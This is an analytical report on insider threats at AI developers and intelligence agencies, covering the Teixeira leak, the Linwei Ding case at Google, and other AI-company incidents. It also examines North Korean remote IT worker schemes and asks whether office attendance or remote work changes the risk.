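Air Force memos that prosecutors filed in court describe three occasions when colleagues became suspicious of Teixeira. VOA quoted from the memos, and The Debrief's *A Counterintelligence Nightmare* gives further details.

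| Date | What colleagues noticed | How they responded |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2022 | He was taking notes on classified intelligence | Two sergeants told him to stop taking such notes in any form |
| 20 October 2022 | He asked "very specific" questions at an intelligence briefing | Superiors told him to stop his "deep dives" and focus on his job, and offered him training for an intelligence career, which he declined |
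| 30 January 2023 | A master sergeant walking the operations floor saw him viewing material unrelated to his job | A memo dated 4 February recorded the incident |

Each observation came from someone on site. The January observation was a chance encounter of a kind that remote work removes, because nobody walks past the screen of a person working alone at home.

According to a prosecution filing quoted in Axios' *Pentagon leak suspect received multiple warnings over classified docs* (2023), Teixeira kept disclosing classified information and boasting about it after the first two warnings. The FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023, 210 days after the September incident. By then, other Discord users had passed on the documents, which had spread across the internet.

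Teixeira's colleagues had seen only part of what he was doing. The Inspector General found no evidence that anyone in his supervisory chain knew about the posts. His online life would have alarmed them most. He ran the server where he posted the secrets, and he regularly talked about violence. At work, they saw a technician who read too much and seemed curious and bored, so offering him a job in intelligence was a reasonable response.

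### Why nobody raised the alarm

The Inspector General found that three members of the unit deliberately withheld information about Teixeira's behaviour that they knew they had to report to security officials. Some people feared the officials would overreact, according to the report. It concluded that if any one of the three had come forward, the officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and shortened the leak by several months.

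This supports the earlier worry that people hesitate to report someone they work with, though the motive is slightly different. These colleagues seem to have thought the likely punishment was too harsh for the offence. A security office could reduce that concern by making its first response small and reversible, such as suspending someone's search permissions for a week while it checked the records.

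His supervisors also failed to follow up. When colleagues confronted him about a note he had made from classified material, nobody checked what he had written or made sure he destroyed it. Supervisors told him to stop searching but left him able to search, although by October the unit already had reason to doubt he would obey.

Teixeira worked night shifts, and the Inspector General found that people on those shifts could spend hours alone in the building. Nobody monitored what they printed, so they could print large numbers of secret documents unnoticed. In that respect, the night shift resembled unmonitored work at home, except that staff had a printer connected to a Top Secret network.

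Computer records could have filled some of the gaps. The prosecution's evidence included his searches on his government computer, and an audit traced his unauthorised reading back to February 2022, seven months before the first written warning. A reviewer working anywhere could have seen from those records that a repair technician was looking up the war in Ukraine. Narrower permissions would have been better, because they would not have depended on anyone noticing what he was doing.

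The case is strong evidence that having colleagues physically present can fail to prevent a leak, but it doesn't show how often this happens. When a sergeant notices something odd, reports it and gets someone's access removed before a leak, there is no trial and usually no public report. Offices may prevent many leaks this way without outsiders hearing about it.

### Sentence and discipline

Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of wilfully retaining and transmitting national defence information. In November, a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison and three years of supervised release. The judge told him it was "truly unfortunate" that others had not done more to stop him, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*.

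Teixeira tried to hide the evidence. Before his arrest he told an online acquaintance to delete all messages, and investigators later found a smashed tablet, laptop and games console in a dumpster at his home. He told a colleague that his phone had flown out of his truck window and that a lorry had run it over. At a court-martial in March 2025 he pleaded guilty to obstructing justice. The Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Pentagon leaker pleads guilty to obstructing justice* (2025) reported that the judge ordered a dishonourable discharge but no jail time.

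In September 2023, the Air National Guard began disciplining 15 other people, ranging in rank from staff sergeant to colonel, for dereliction of duty. It relieved the wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley, and permanently removed two commanders it had already suspended. The Air Force had also taken the wing's intelligence group off its mission and given the work to other units.

Punishing people who keep quiet should make the next witness more likely to report. It could also make supervisors more reluctant to write memos, since a memo proves that they knew. A company that wants candid records of small incidents would have to be more lenient with a supervisor who recorded a problem but misjudged it than with one who hid it.

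### Changes after the leak

The day after the arrest, President Biden told the military and intelligence agencies to further secure sensitive information and limit its distribution, according to Fortune (2023). That summer, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered the department to confirm that people with access to SCI still needed it and to track Top Secret material more closely. He also asked for plans to detect electronic devices in SCIFs and for a new office to coordinate work on insider threats.

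The U.S. Air Force enforced need-to-know more strictly for electronic and paper documents. It gave staff clearer rules on reporting worrying behaviour, improved its training and issued new guidance on layers of physical security. It also promised to transfer people's security records when they moved to a new post.

These changes address some of the failures better than others. Stricter need-to-know rules would have denied Teixeira access to the documents. Device detectors would have done little to stop him, because he carried paper home and photographed it there. Clearer reporting rules help people who are unsure of their duty, but the three who held back already understood theirs. Public documents describe the changes the government ordered in far more detail than their results, and there appears to be no published test of whether cleared staff now report colleagues sooner.

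### Telework on classified matters

US rules on telework depend mainly on the material a person handles. The Telework Enhancement Act of 2010 requires agencies to have a telework policy, but it excludes employees who work daily with secure materials that their agency head considers unsuitable for telework. Under the Defense Department's telework instruction, jobs that involve classified material every day are also normally ineligible. An analyst with the highest clearance might therefore write an unclassified training manual at home, then return to the secure facility (SCIF) to read an intercepted message.

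When Microsoft sent its staff home because of the pandemic in March 2020, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, announced staggered shifts and flexible schedules to reduce contact between its staff. For less sensitive work, the Defense Department expanded its supply of devices that can reach Secret networks from outside the office, but intelligence at the SCI level still required an accredited room.

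In January 2025, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to end remote work and bring staff back in person full time, though agency heads could grant exemptions. The order did not mention leaks or security, so it is not evidence that the government had found telework to be a security risk.

Leaks from secure buildings do not show that offices are more dangerous than homes. When prosecutors asked a court to detain Teixeira, they cited the cases of two contractors who, like him, had taken documents out of secure workplaces. Reality Winner mailed a secret report to a news outlet, and Harold Martin hoarded classified material at his house. But nearly everyone with access to such documents has to use them in a secure workplace, so most thefts will start there whatever the relative risk. A fair comparison would need a group of people who handled the same material at home, which the rules are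 meant to prevent.

### Protected channels for people with secrets

At his court-martial, Teixeira said he had been "exposing and correcting the lies" that Biden had told about the war in Ukraine, according to NBC Boston's *Leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty in military court, to be dishonorably discharged* (2025). The U.S. Department of Justice said he wanted to impress anonymous friends online. That account fits his conduct better, because he shared the documents with a chat group, took requests and told people to keep quiet when the story broke. He also had a political reason to recast his motive by then, since CBS News reported that he called on Trump, Biden's opponent, to reverse his convictions.

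If he had wanted to report wrongdoing, he had lawful ways to do it. Federal law protects members of the armed forces who take complaints to an inspector general or a member of Congress, though classified details may go only to people with authority to receive them. For staff and contractors at intelligence agencies, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 sets out a route to Congress:

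1. The person takes an "urgent concern", such as a serious breach of the law, to an inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible.
3. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress.

If the inspector general rejects or distorts a complaint, the person who made it may go to the committees directly, but must first tell the inspector general and get instructions on how to do so securely.

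This route depends on officials who may not want to pass the complaint on. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it urgent and credible. The committees learned of the complaint from the inspector general.

Agencies can retaliate against employees by revoking their security clearance, a risk most workers never face, and people who lose their clearance usually lose their job as well. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance decision. A 2012 presidential directive forbids agencies from revoking a clearance as punishment for a protected disclosure and lets the employee appeal to a panel of inspectors general, but the panel can only recommend a remedy.

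Secrecy also removes most of the advantages that working from home might give a whistleblower. Cleared staff can't take the evidence home to reread, and they can't show it to a lawyer who lacks the right clearance. Asking a trusted colleague whether something looks wrong may break the rules if that colleague has no need to know. Compartmentalisation also makes it harder for staff who are worried about a programme to learn whether it has approval they haven't seen.

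### What a private company could copy

An AI developer needs no government power to copy the controls that would have mattered most at Otis. It could let technicians repair a system without letting them read its contents, review unusual searches, and log or block printing. It could also put its most sensitive research in rooms where nobody may bring a phone, and some proposals for AI security would apply SCIF standards to such work. Of these controls, only the phone-free rooms require people to come to an office.

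Government vetting is harder for a company to reproduce. A company can check references and, with an applicant's consent, criminal and credit records, but it can't search intelligence files. A 1988 federal law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors, which some intelligence agencies use to screen staff. These limits may matter less than they seem to, because Teixeira passed full government vetting.

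Companies can't threaten their staff with the Espionage Act unless the material concerns national defence. They can dismiss people, sue them and ask prosecutors to charge them with stealing trade secrets. Harsher penalties may deter someone who weighs the risks before selling model weights, but they did not deter Teixeira, who was 21 and wanted to impress his friends.

Staff at private companies have one clear advantage in reporting wrongdoing over government staff who handle classified information. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official to report a suspected violation of law, and the lawyer needs no security clearance. The protection would not cover an engineer who believes a launch is dangerous but legal, so a developer would need its own channel for such objections, ideally to someone who does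 not report to the managers running the launch.

The duty to report colleagues is the easiest part of the system to write into an employment contract, but it may also be the riskiest. Teixeira's superiors became suspicious partly because he asked very specific questions about work that was not his own. An engineer who suspects that another team has rushed a safety test will ask the same kind of questions. If the developer tells its staff to report that behaviour to security, engineers may stop asking, and the people running the test could easily use the rule to get rid of anyone who persists. Security staff would need to find out why someone was asking questions before restricting their access, and to keep the answer from the team being criticised.

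## Linwei Ding at Google, and other losses from AI developers

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of the company's AI trade secrets to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he secretly took a job with a Chinese start-up, and he later founded one of his own. While he was in China in December 2023, an intern scanned his badge at his office in California to make it look as if he were at work. Prosecutors took the case to trial, so much more is known publicly about it than about most losses from AI developers.

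### What Ding could open

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, where it trains its Gemini models and rents computing power to other companies. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him authorised access to confidential material about the equipment, the software and the AI models they supported.

Ding took documents that described in detail how Google designs its AI chips and joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. These trade secrets did not include model weights.

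The two sides disagreed about how well Google had protected the files. Prosecutors said that only staff whose work related to the most sensitive material could open it. Ding's lawyers replied that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google labelled confidential files inconsistently, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury sided with the prosecutors. Tighter permissions would have reduced the number of people who could steal the files, but they might not have stopped Ding, because he worked on much of the equipment the files described.

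### A year of copying

The Wire China, a business magazine that covered the trial, traces the theft to Ding's search for a job. In spring 2022 a recruiter introduced him to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that needed a chief technology officer. The two men spoke by video in May. On 21 May Ding uploaded 129 files from his work laptop to his personal account. He uploaded more in two further rounds that summer, for a total of nearly 600.

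By spring 2023 Ding had transferred 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors treated 105 of these documents, totaling 2,425 pages, as trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the trade secrets at more than two thousand pages.

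Google did not discover these uploads until the end of 2023. A member of its security team testified that Ding had copied the text in a way that stripped out details the monitoring software relied on. The software that tracked uploads and downloads also recorded six million events a day.

Ding spent the summer of 2022 in California, so he took almost half the documents before his first long stay in China. He could have used the same laptop and account at the office or at home, so it hardly matters where he was when he took them. Unlike Teixeira, Ding was reading material that matched his job, and a colleague who glanced at his screen would have seen an engineer making notes about his work, as he had done since his first day.

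That August, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's staff about Google's internal document library. Ding, who still worked at Google, replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he gave the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. But if he had explained Google's methods to Rongshu's engineers from memory, there would have been no file transfer to find.

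### Two companies Google did not know about

Rongshu offered Ding about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. He travelled to China in late October 2022, stayed for almost five months and joined meetings with investors. He left Rongshu in April 2023, and by the end of May he was running his own start-up, Zhisuan. It planned to sell software for managing large groups of AI chips. Google relies on such software to run its data centres.

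Zhisuan won a place with MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in young companies. Prosecutors alleged that Ding had invented a reference for his application, using an email account in the name of a Google vice-president. On 24 November he pitched the company to investors in Beijing. In a document from the same week, Zhisuan proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

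Ding's contract with Google barred outside work that conflicted with its business, and he did not tell the company about either job. Google also instructed staff to report remote work from abroad, and automatically limited network access for people travelling to China. An employer can learn from such measures that someone is in Beijing, but not that he is raising money there for a competitor.

### The badge scans

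On 2 December 2023, while still in China, Ding uploaded another 66 files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Some of the files contained information about its employees, and the security team suspected that he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues.

Bradley Fuller, an investigator, called Ding by video on 8 December at nine in the morning California time, which was one in the morning in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding denied that he was looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted all the Google material in his possession. Fuller then closed the case.

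The intern scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his building in California on Monday 4 December, Wednesday 6 December and the Friday of that call. Those scans would look like an ordinary hybrid week. She told the court that Ding had not mentioned he was going to China to raise money for a start-up.

Google's security system compared where staff scanned their badges with where their accounts connected to the network, and was supposed to alert the security team if the two didn't match. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the discrepancy in Ding's case.

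The intern's testimony suggests a possible reason the alarm failed. She said that after Google introduced a return-to-office policy in 2023, it was not uncommon for employees to scan badges for their colleagues. If 500 people at a large company did this on the same day, the security team could face hundreds of false alarms caused by people avoiding a commute, and might start to ignore them. This is a guess, and a connection from another country should have stood out even among hundreds from nearby suburbs.

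A badge record is better evidence of where a card was than of where its owner was. It becomes less reliable when an employer uses it to enforce attendance, because otherwise honest staff then have a reason to falsify it. Google's attendance policy may therefore have damaged data that its security team also needed. The building-pass records in the study of London traders are more reliable, because the traders who stayed at home during lockdown had permission and little to gain by pretending to be in the office.

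The intern's role also fits the prediction that newcomers in a shared office pick up bad habits quickly. If her colleagues were scanning badges for each other, she would not have been alarmed when an engineer she had worked for asked her to do the same.

Google had more reliable checks available. Its entrance cameras had filmed the intern with Ding's badge, but investigators did not look at the footage until the end of December. The company could also have checked whether Ding's laptop joined the building's network on the days when his badge entered. The simplest way to test Ding's story would have been for Fuller to ask to see him in person that afternoon. This test is easier when staff work nearby than when they all work remotely, but it helps only if someone thinks to use it.

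### A tip from outside

Ding returned to California in late December and resigned on the 26th. Two days later he tried to open many internal documents, including some that Google would not let him see.

Google's security team learned of Ding's presentation in Beijing from someone outside the company, not from its own alerts. About an hour later, it suspended his network access. Investigators then reviewed his past activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

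The next morning Ding entered the campus with a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in to Google's network, without success. He still deleted thousands of files from the laptop before the company locked it remotely about half an hour later. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

If guards or managers had actually checked attendance, Ding would have found it hard to run a company in China while drawing a salary in California, and he would probably have had to resign sooner. Checking attendance would not have prevented the theft of the trade secrets, because he had finished taking them by spring 2023, before he founded Zhisuan.

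### Conviction, partial acquittal and sentence

On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

In June, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected Ding's request for a new trial, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and his company (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). But on 20 August he overturned all seven espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

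Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage partly because Ding had courted state-linked customers and applied to a government talent programme in late 2023, months after he took the files. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's view that by then Ding merely wanted "to make money off the Chinese government". The Justice Department had described the January verdict as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, which is no longer accurate.

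On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

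Each theft count carried a maximum sentence of ten years. A short sentence may do little to deter someone who hopes to build a company on stolen designs, so developers can't rely on the courts to make up for weak controls.

### A recorder in an OpenAI conference room

An alleged attempt to obtain secrets from OpenAI in 2026 depended on access to its offices. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company found an audio recorder hidden behind a television on 30 September. OpenAI reported it to the FBI and fired an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom agents arrested the following week. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) states that he was charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

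Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since 2025 and previously at Meta, according to Combs (2026), in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'*, whose title quotes his lawyer. A judge ordered him held without bail on 19 October as a flight risk after prosecutors cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The charge remains an allegation, and the criminal complaint contains no explanation of what he might have wanted to do with any recordings.

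The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. Footage from elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near the room, which he was not authorized to use, about six times in September. OpenAI then added a camera, which the FBI says filmed him entering and checking behind the television. Investigators also found that he had repeatedly used a workplace software tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars.

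OpenAI said it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. But a recorder in a conference room could capture researchers discussing algorithmic insights, which file permissions can't prevent. A remote employee can also record a video call, but normally only one they joined. Requiring more people to work in the office would have given the recorder more conversations to pick up. Locking the door would have been more useful, since Alfozan allegedly entered a room he was already forbidden to use.

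### A disputed departure from xAI

In August 2025 xAI (now SpaceXAI) sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers. The complaint alleged that Li had accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and then copied confidential files, including material about its Grok models, from his work laptop to his own storage. xAI said that it discovered the copying by reviewing its logs after he resigned, and that he admitted taking files in a meeting with the company.

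In September 2025 federal judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor. xAI then sued OpenAI as well, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 Lin dismissed that complaint because xAI had not pointed to misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to amend it. She did not decide in that ruling whether Li had stolen anything.

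If xAI's account is right, the theft needed only a work laptop and an internet connection, which an engineer also has in the office. The period just before a resignation matters more here than where the engineer works. A company could look more closely at large transfers by people who have just sold their shares or announced that they are leaving, whether they work remotely or in the office. It would need to check promptly, because xAI says it did not find the copying until about two weeks after Li resigned.

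### A release mistake at Anthropic

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included about half a million lines of internal source code in an update to Claude Code, its programming assistant. An outside researcher noticed the same day, and copies spread before Anthropic could withdraw the code. The company blamed human error in preparing the release and said that no customer data or credentials had been exposed.

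Anthropic hires remotely more readily than its main rivals, but no public evidence connects the mistake to remote work. Sitting together might make a release mistake a little less likely, judging by the code quality at the online retailer. An automatic check that blocks the publication of internal files would prevent this mistake much more reliably.

### Open documents at a supplier

AI developers also share secrets with suppliers, whose staff don't follow the developers' office rules. Scale AI hires large numbers of contractors, many of them working from home, to write and rate examples for training AI models. In June 2025 Business Insider found thousands of pages of Scale's project documents that anyone with the link could open. They included confidential instructions for work on Google's models and details of projects for Meta and xAI. Scale said it would investigate, and it stopped staff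 from sharing documents publicly. There was no public evidence that a rival had used the material.

Remote work probably did contribute here, because open links are a convenient way to reach thousands of scattered people who come and go. But Scale could have kept the same workforce and required each person to log in. A developer that brought all its own employees back to the office would have been just as exposed. The case therefore supports limiting what contractors receive more than it supports restricting where employees work.

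### Comparing the incidents

| Incident | Type of loss | Where the person worked | Was remote access needed? | How it was discovered | Would an office rule plausibly have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google (convicted of theft, appealing) | Theft of design documents | California, with long stays in China | Not for the early copying, but he made the December 2023 upload from China | Outside tip about his presentation | Real attendance checks might have ended his double life sooner, but too late to protect the trade secrets |
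| Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) | Attempt to record conversations | San Francisco office | No | OpenAI found the recorder in the room | No. Fewer people in the room would have meant less to record |
| Li, xAI (alleged) | Theft of files before a job change | Unclear where he was when he allegedly copied the files | No | Review of logs after he resigned | Probably not |
| Anthropic | Accidental publication of source code | Unknown | No | Outside researcher | Only if sitting together would have prevented the mistake |
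| Scale AI | Exposure of clients' documents by a supplier | Many contractors at home | Yes, contractors needed to open documents online | Journalists | Not a rule at the developers. On-site work at Scale might have reduced the need for open links |

None of the five cases clearly required an employee of the developer to work from home, but this does not show that remote work is safe, because detected cases are not a random sample of losses. Ding might have escaped notice if he had never spoken in public, and a researcher who memorises a training method and describes it to a rival will probably never appear in a table like this one. If remote thieves are harder to catch, public cases will make offices look more dangerous than they are.

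Companies and prosecutors also choose which cases the public hears about. xAI had a commercial reason to accuse a competitor's recruit. *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Apple has also sued OpenAI, with allegations that include stolen laptops and "secret moles". Prosecutors seem to favour cases with a foreign connection. In another such case, a grand jury indicted three engineers in February 2026 for allegedly conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. The US Department of Justice alleges in *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* that confidential data went to Iran. A company that quietly dismisses someone for copying files may leave no public record.

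The comparison also depends on which incidents the table includes. It leaves out press leaks, including those for which OpenAI has dismissed staff. It also leaves out North Korean workers hired remotely under false identities, a method that depends on employers never meeting them. Adding those workers would make remote hiring look considerably worse.

Measuring the risk of remote work would require knowing how many people worked remotely and in the office, and what they could access, even with a complete list of thefts. Suppose a developer with 4,000 office staff and 500 remote staff had four thefts by office staff and two by remote staff. The office would have twice as many thefts, but the rate would be four per 1,000 among remote staff and one per 1,000 among office staff.

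A developer could get better evidence by choosing a few hundred employees from both groups at random each year and examining their file transfers closely. The sample would include people nobody had reported or suspected. This check would still miss secrets that people carried out in their heads.

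## North Korean workers hired remotely under false identities

Google knew who Linwei Ding was, but a company that recruits entirely over the internet may not know a new employee's real identity. Thousands of North Korean IT workers pose as people from other countries, get remote jobs at Western companies and hand over most of their pay to their government, which spends some of it on nuclear weapons. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), a public warning from October, puts the government's share of their pay at 85% to 90%.

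### A name, a helper and a laptop

The workers apply under false identities, often those of real Americans, so a check on the name may turn up a real citizen with a clean record. After hiring the worker, the company mails a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper connects it to the internet. The worker controls it from abroad. The company's records show one of its own laptops on an American home connection, as they would for an honest remote employee.

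Officials call a home that hosts these workers' laptops a laptop farm. Fortune (2025) reported that one helper, Christina Chapman, looked after laptops at her house, installed remote-access software and filled in identity forms. She labelled each device with the company and the stolen identity it belonged to. The judge who sentenced her ordered her to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged the North Koreans.

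Helpers now do more than look after equipment. The FBI found that North Korean teams were paying Americans, particularly people short of money, to appear on camera, do job interviews, attend meetings and give fingerprints. Some teams also pass the work to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria. A manager could therefore check one person's passport, interview a second and receive code from a third, without dealing with the North Korean who collects most of the salary.

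The FBI adds that the teams have spread their laptops over more homes so that they lose less in any one raid. This fits the FBI's own raids, which have recovered fewer devices per location over time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated, Nationwide Actions* (June 2025) reports that agents recovered more than 70 laptops and other devices from eight places in October 2024, about nine from each, and about 137 laptops from 21 places in June 2025, between six and seven from each. The department's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions* (2026) gives a total of about 187 devices for an operation that covered more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas, fewer than five from each. These averages are rough because some of the places were only suspected laptop farms and the last total may include devices from elsewhere.

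### The cases of 2025 and 2026

The best-documented operation was based in New Jersey. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026), the operation used the identities of at least 80 Americans. Its manager, Kejia Wang, supervised at least five helpers, who kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. Employers lost at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other costs.

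Oleksandr Didenko sold stolen identities to the workers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*). According to The Hacker News' *U.S. Shuts Down Over 40 Laptop Farms* (2026), the most recent large indictment, from October 2026, covers a scheme that ran from about 2019 to July 2025.

| Case | Employers | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, New Jersey | More than 100 | Over $5 million for North Korea | 108 and 92 months in prison |
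| Oleksandr Didenko, Kyiv | 40 | Didenko agreed to forfeit over $1.4 million | 60 months in prison |
| Indictment of October 2026 | More than 70 | About $3 million for the workers | 14 people charged, two arrested |
| Thefts from an Atlanta company and a Serbian one (alleged) | 2 | Over $900,000 in stolen cryptocurrency | Four North Koreans charged in 2025, none arrested at that time |

The October indictment and the Texas raids may concern different operations. Greig (2026) asked the Justice Department whether they were linked and got no reply (*Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*).

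Over several years, the New Jersey operation earned only about $50,000 from each company, and the one in the October indictment about $43,000. Most American software engineers earn more than that in a year, so many of the jobs were probably short, part-time or badly paid. But the prosecutions cover a tiny part of the total, which the law firm Baker McKenzie, citing the US Treasury, puts at nearly $800 million for 2024.

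Most of the people courts have sentenced are helpers. Matthew Knoot of Nashville and Erick Prince of New York, in separate cases, each got 18 months for hosting laptops, according to HSToday's *DOJ Sentences 2 Men in North Korean Remote IT Worker Scheme*. In April 2026 the other eight people indicted in the New Jersey case were still at large. Long sentences may make helpers harder to recruit but are unlikely to deter workers beyond the reach of American courts.

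### Inside an AI defence contractor

One of the employers in the New Jersey case was a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment and technologies. Between 19 January and 2 April 2024, someone overseas used the company's laptop to access its files without permission and stole technical data. Some of the data was marked as controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on exporting military technology.

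Of the known cases in these prosecutions, this one comes closest to involving an AI developer, and it shows that remote impostors can reach material a government wants to keep from foreigners. The Justice Department does not name the contractor or describe the stolen data in detail. Nothing in its account suggests that the thief took model weights or algorithmic insights. It also doesn't name the other hundred or so employers, so outsiders can't tell whether they included a frontier AI developer.

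A worker who only wants a salary is still likely to leak data. The FBI warns that these workers almost always take data out of the company, because most of them have to record their screens to prove to their own bosses that they are working. If such a worker joined a research team, the recordings would capture whatever the team shared in documents and video calls, including its algorithmic insights. The recordings are stored on the worker's own device, so software that tracks file transfers from the company laptop could easily miss them.

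Some workers wait months before they steal. In the Atlanta case, prosecutors allege that one man joined a blockchain company in about December 2020 and stole $740,000 in March 2022, after his employer had come to trust him with its cryptocurrency. They allege that another man waited about nine months before stealing from the Serbian company. He also recommended a new recruit, "Peter Xiao", who was a third member of the group. A colleague's referral provides little assurance if nobody has met that colleague. The indictment describes the group as a co-located team in the United Arab Emirates, so its members did not need to collaborate remotely with each other.

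### AI tools at the interview and on the job

AI developers know about the scheme partly because the workers use their products. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean operatives who used its Claude models to invent work histories, write applications, prepare for interviews and get help during coding tests. Interview preparation made up 10% of their activity, while about 80% looked like the activity of people who already had jobs. Most of it was ordinary programming, especially building web pages.

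Anthropic concluded that the operatives could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without help. They also struggled with office small talk. In one simulated example from Anthropic's report, a user asks what a message about the season's first picnic meant. A teammate at the next desk would probably notice such confusion sooner than one who only exchanges messages, but many honest immigrants would be confused too.

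Government warnings describe a more capable workforce than Anthropic does. The *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which several governments issued jointly in July, states that the workers often have high-level IT skills. Both descriptions could be right, because people who need help with everything show up most in Claude's records, while a skilled engineer who asks for occasional help looks like any other customer. If Anthropic is right about the less skilled group, North Korea no longer has to train people for years before sending them to interviews, and can fill more jobs.

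OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts that produced material for apparently fraudulent remote-job applications. OpenAI could not determine the users' locations or nationalities, but their behaviour matched public accounts of the North Korean scheme. Some may have been contractors who filled in applications and ran equipment, including inside the United States.

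These reports are about the misuse of products. Anthropic's case study does not discuss whether the company has hired or turned away such a worker. Anthropic pays well and hires remotely more readily than its rivals, so it would be an obvious target, but that is a guess about motive and does not show that any such worker was hired.

### Hiring a stranger and sending a colleague home

Remote hiring means hiring someone without meeting them in person, while remote work means doing the job away from the office. A company can allow one without the other. A developer could interview a researcher in San Francisco, check her passport, have her work beside the team for a year and then let her work from Montana. It could also hire an engineer by video and require him to work in the office from his first day, which an impostor in another country would struggle to do.

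In the North Korean cases, companies repeatedly gave laptops, accounts and salaries to people whose real identities they did not know. The workers relied on never having to meet anyone at the company in person. Full-time office attendance would have blocked the usual version of the scheme, because someone would have had to come in every day and do the work. Offices have a clearer advantage here than in any of the other cases so far.

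However, the advantage only concerns impostors. These cases are not evidence that the researcher in Montana becomes more likely to steal once she leaves the office, and they do not show how likely any particular remote recruit is to be an impostor.

A related risk of remote work is that someone may impersonate a known colleague. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes a separate scheme aimed at the cryptocurrency industry and open-source software maintainers. Hackers take over a victim's messaging account, invite the victim's contacts to a fake video meeting and play an old recording of the victim's face. They then blame a technical fault and send a "fix" that installs malicious software. The FBI attributes thefts of more than $400 million in 18 months to this method.

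Office workers can fall for the same call, since the invitation seems to come from someone they know outside the company. But teams that meet only on video have more reason to treat a familiar face on a screen as proof of identity. A company could reduce the risk by requiring staff to confirm unusual requests through a separate channel, such as a phone call to a number they already have.

### How far meeting in person helps

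In January 2025, the FBI (2025) advised companies to do as much of their hiring and onboarding as possible in person. The joint alert of July 2026 also recommends in-person interviews, but warns that workers increasingly use stand-ins, some of whom meet the employer face to face. It gives no figures on how many impostors such meetings stop. The FBI says that the teams hire more helpers partly to evade companies' improved detection, which is some indirect evidence that checks make the scheme harder.

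An in-person identity check shows that the visitor matches the passport, but not that the visitor is the person who will do the job. A company would learn more if the people who interviewed the candidate by video were also in the room, and if the candidate solved a problem in front of them without an AI model's help. It would still learn little about the candidate's honesty. The Air National Guard knew who Jack Teixeira was, and he had passed a government background investigation, but he still leaked classified documents.

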